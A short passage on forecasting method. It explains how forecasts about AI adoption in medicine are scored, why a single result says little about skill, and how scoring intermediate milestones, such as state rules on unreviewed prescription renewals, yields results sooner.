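One result shows very little about a forecaster's skill. If the answer to the AI doctor question is no, Manifold's traders score 0.0025 for their 5% forecast, but anyone who said 0% without considering the question scores a perfect 0. If a forecaster gives each of 25 questions an 8% chance, about two should turn out yes. If none do, the forecaster may be too optimistic about adoption, and if six do, too pessimistic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the shortage of resolved forecasts as a weakness of AI forecasting, and there are even fewer for adoption in licensed professions.

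A forecaster can get more results sooner by also scoring a forecast for each step that the main forecast depends on. By 2028, two years before the main question closes, it will be known whether states with a quarter of the population permit unreviewed renewals. A forecast of 0.35 would score 0.42 if they do and 0.12 if they don't. The forecaster could also score forecasts of uptake in Utah every year, if the state publishes how many renewals no clinician reviewed.
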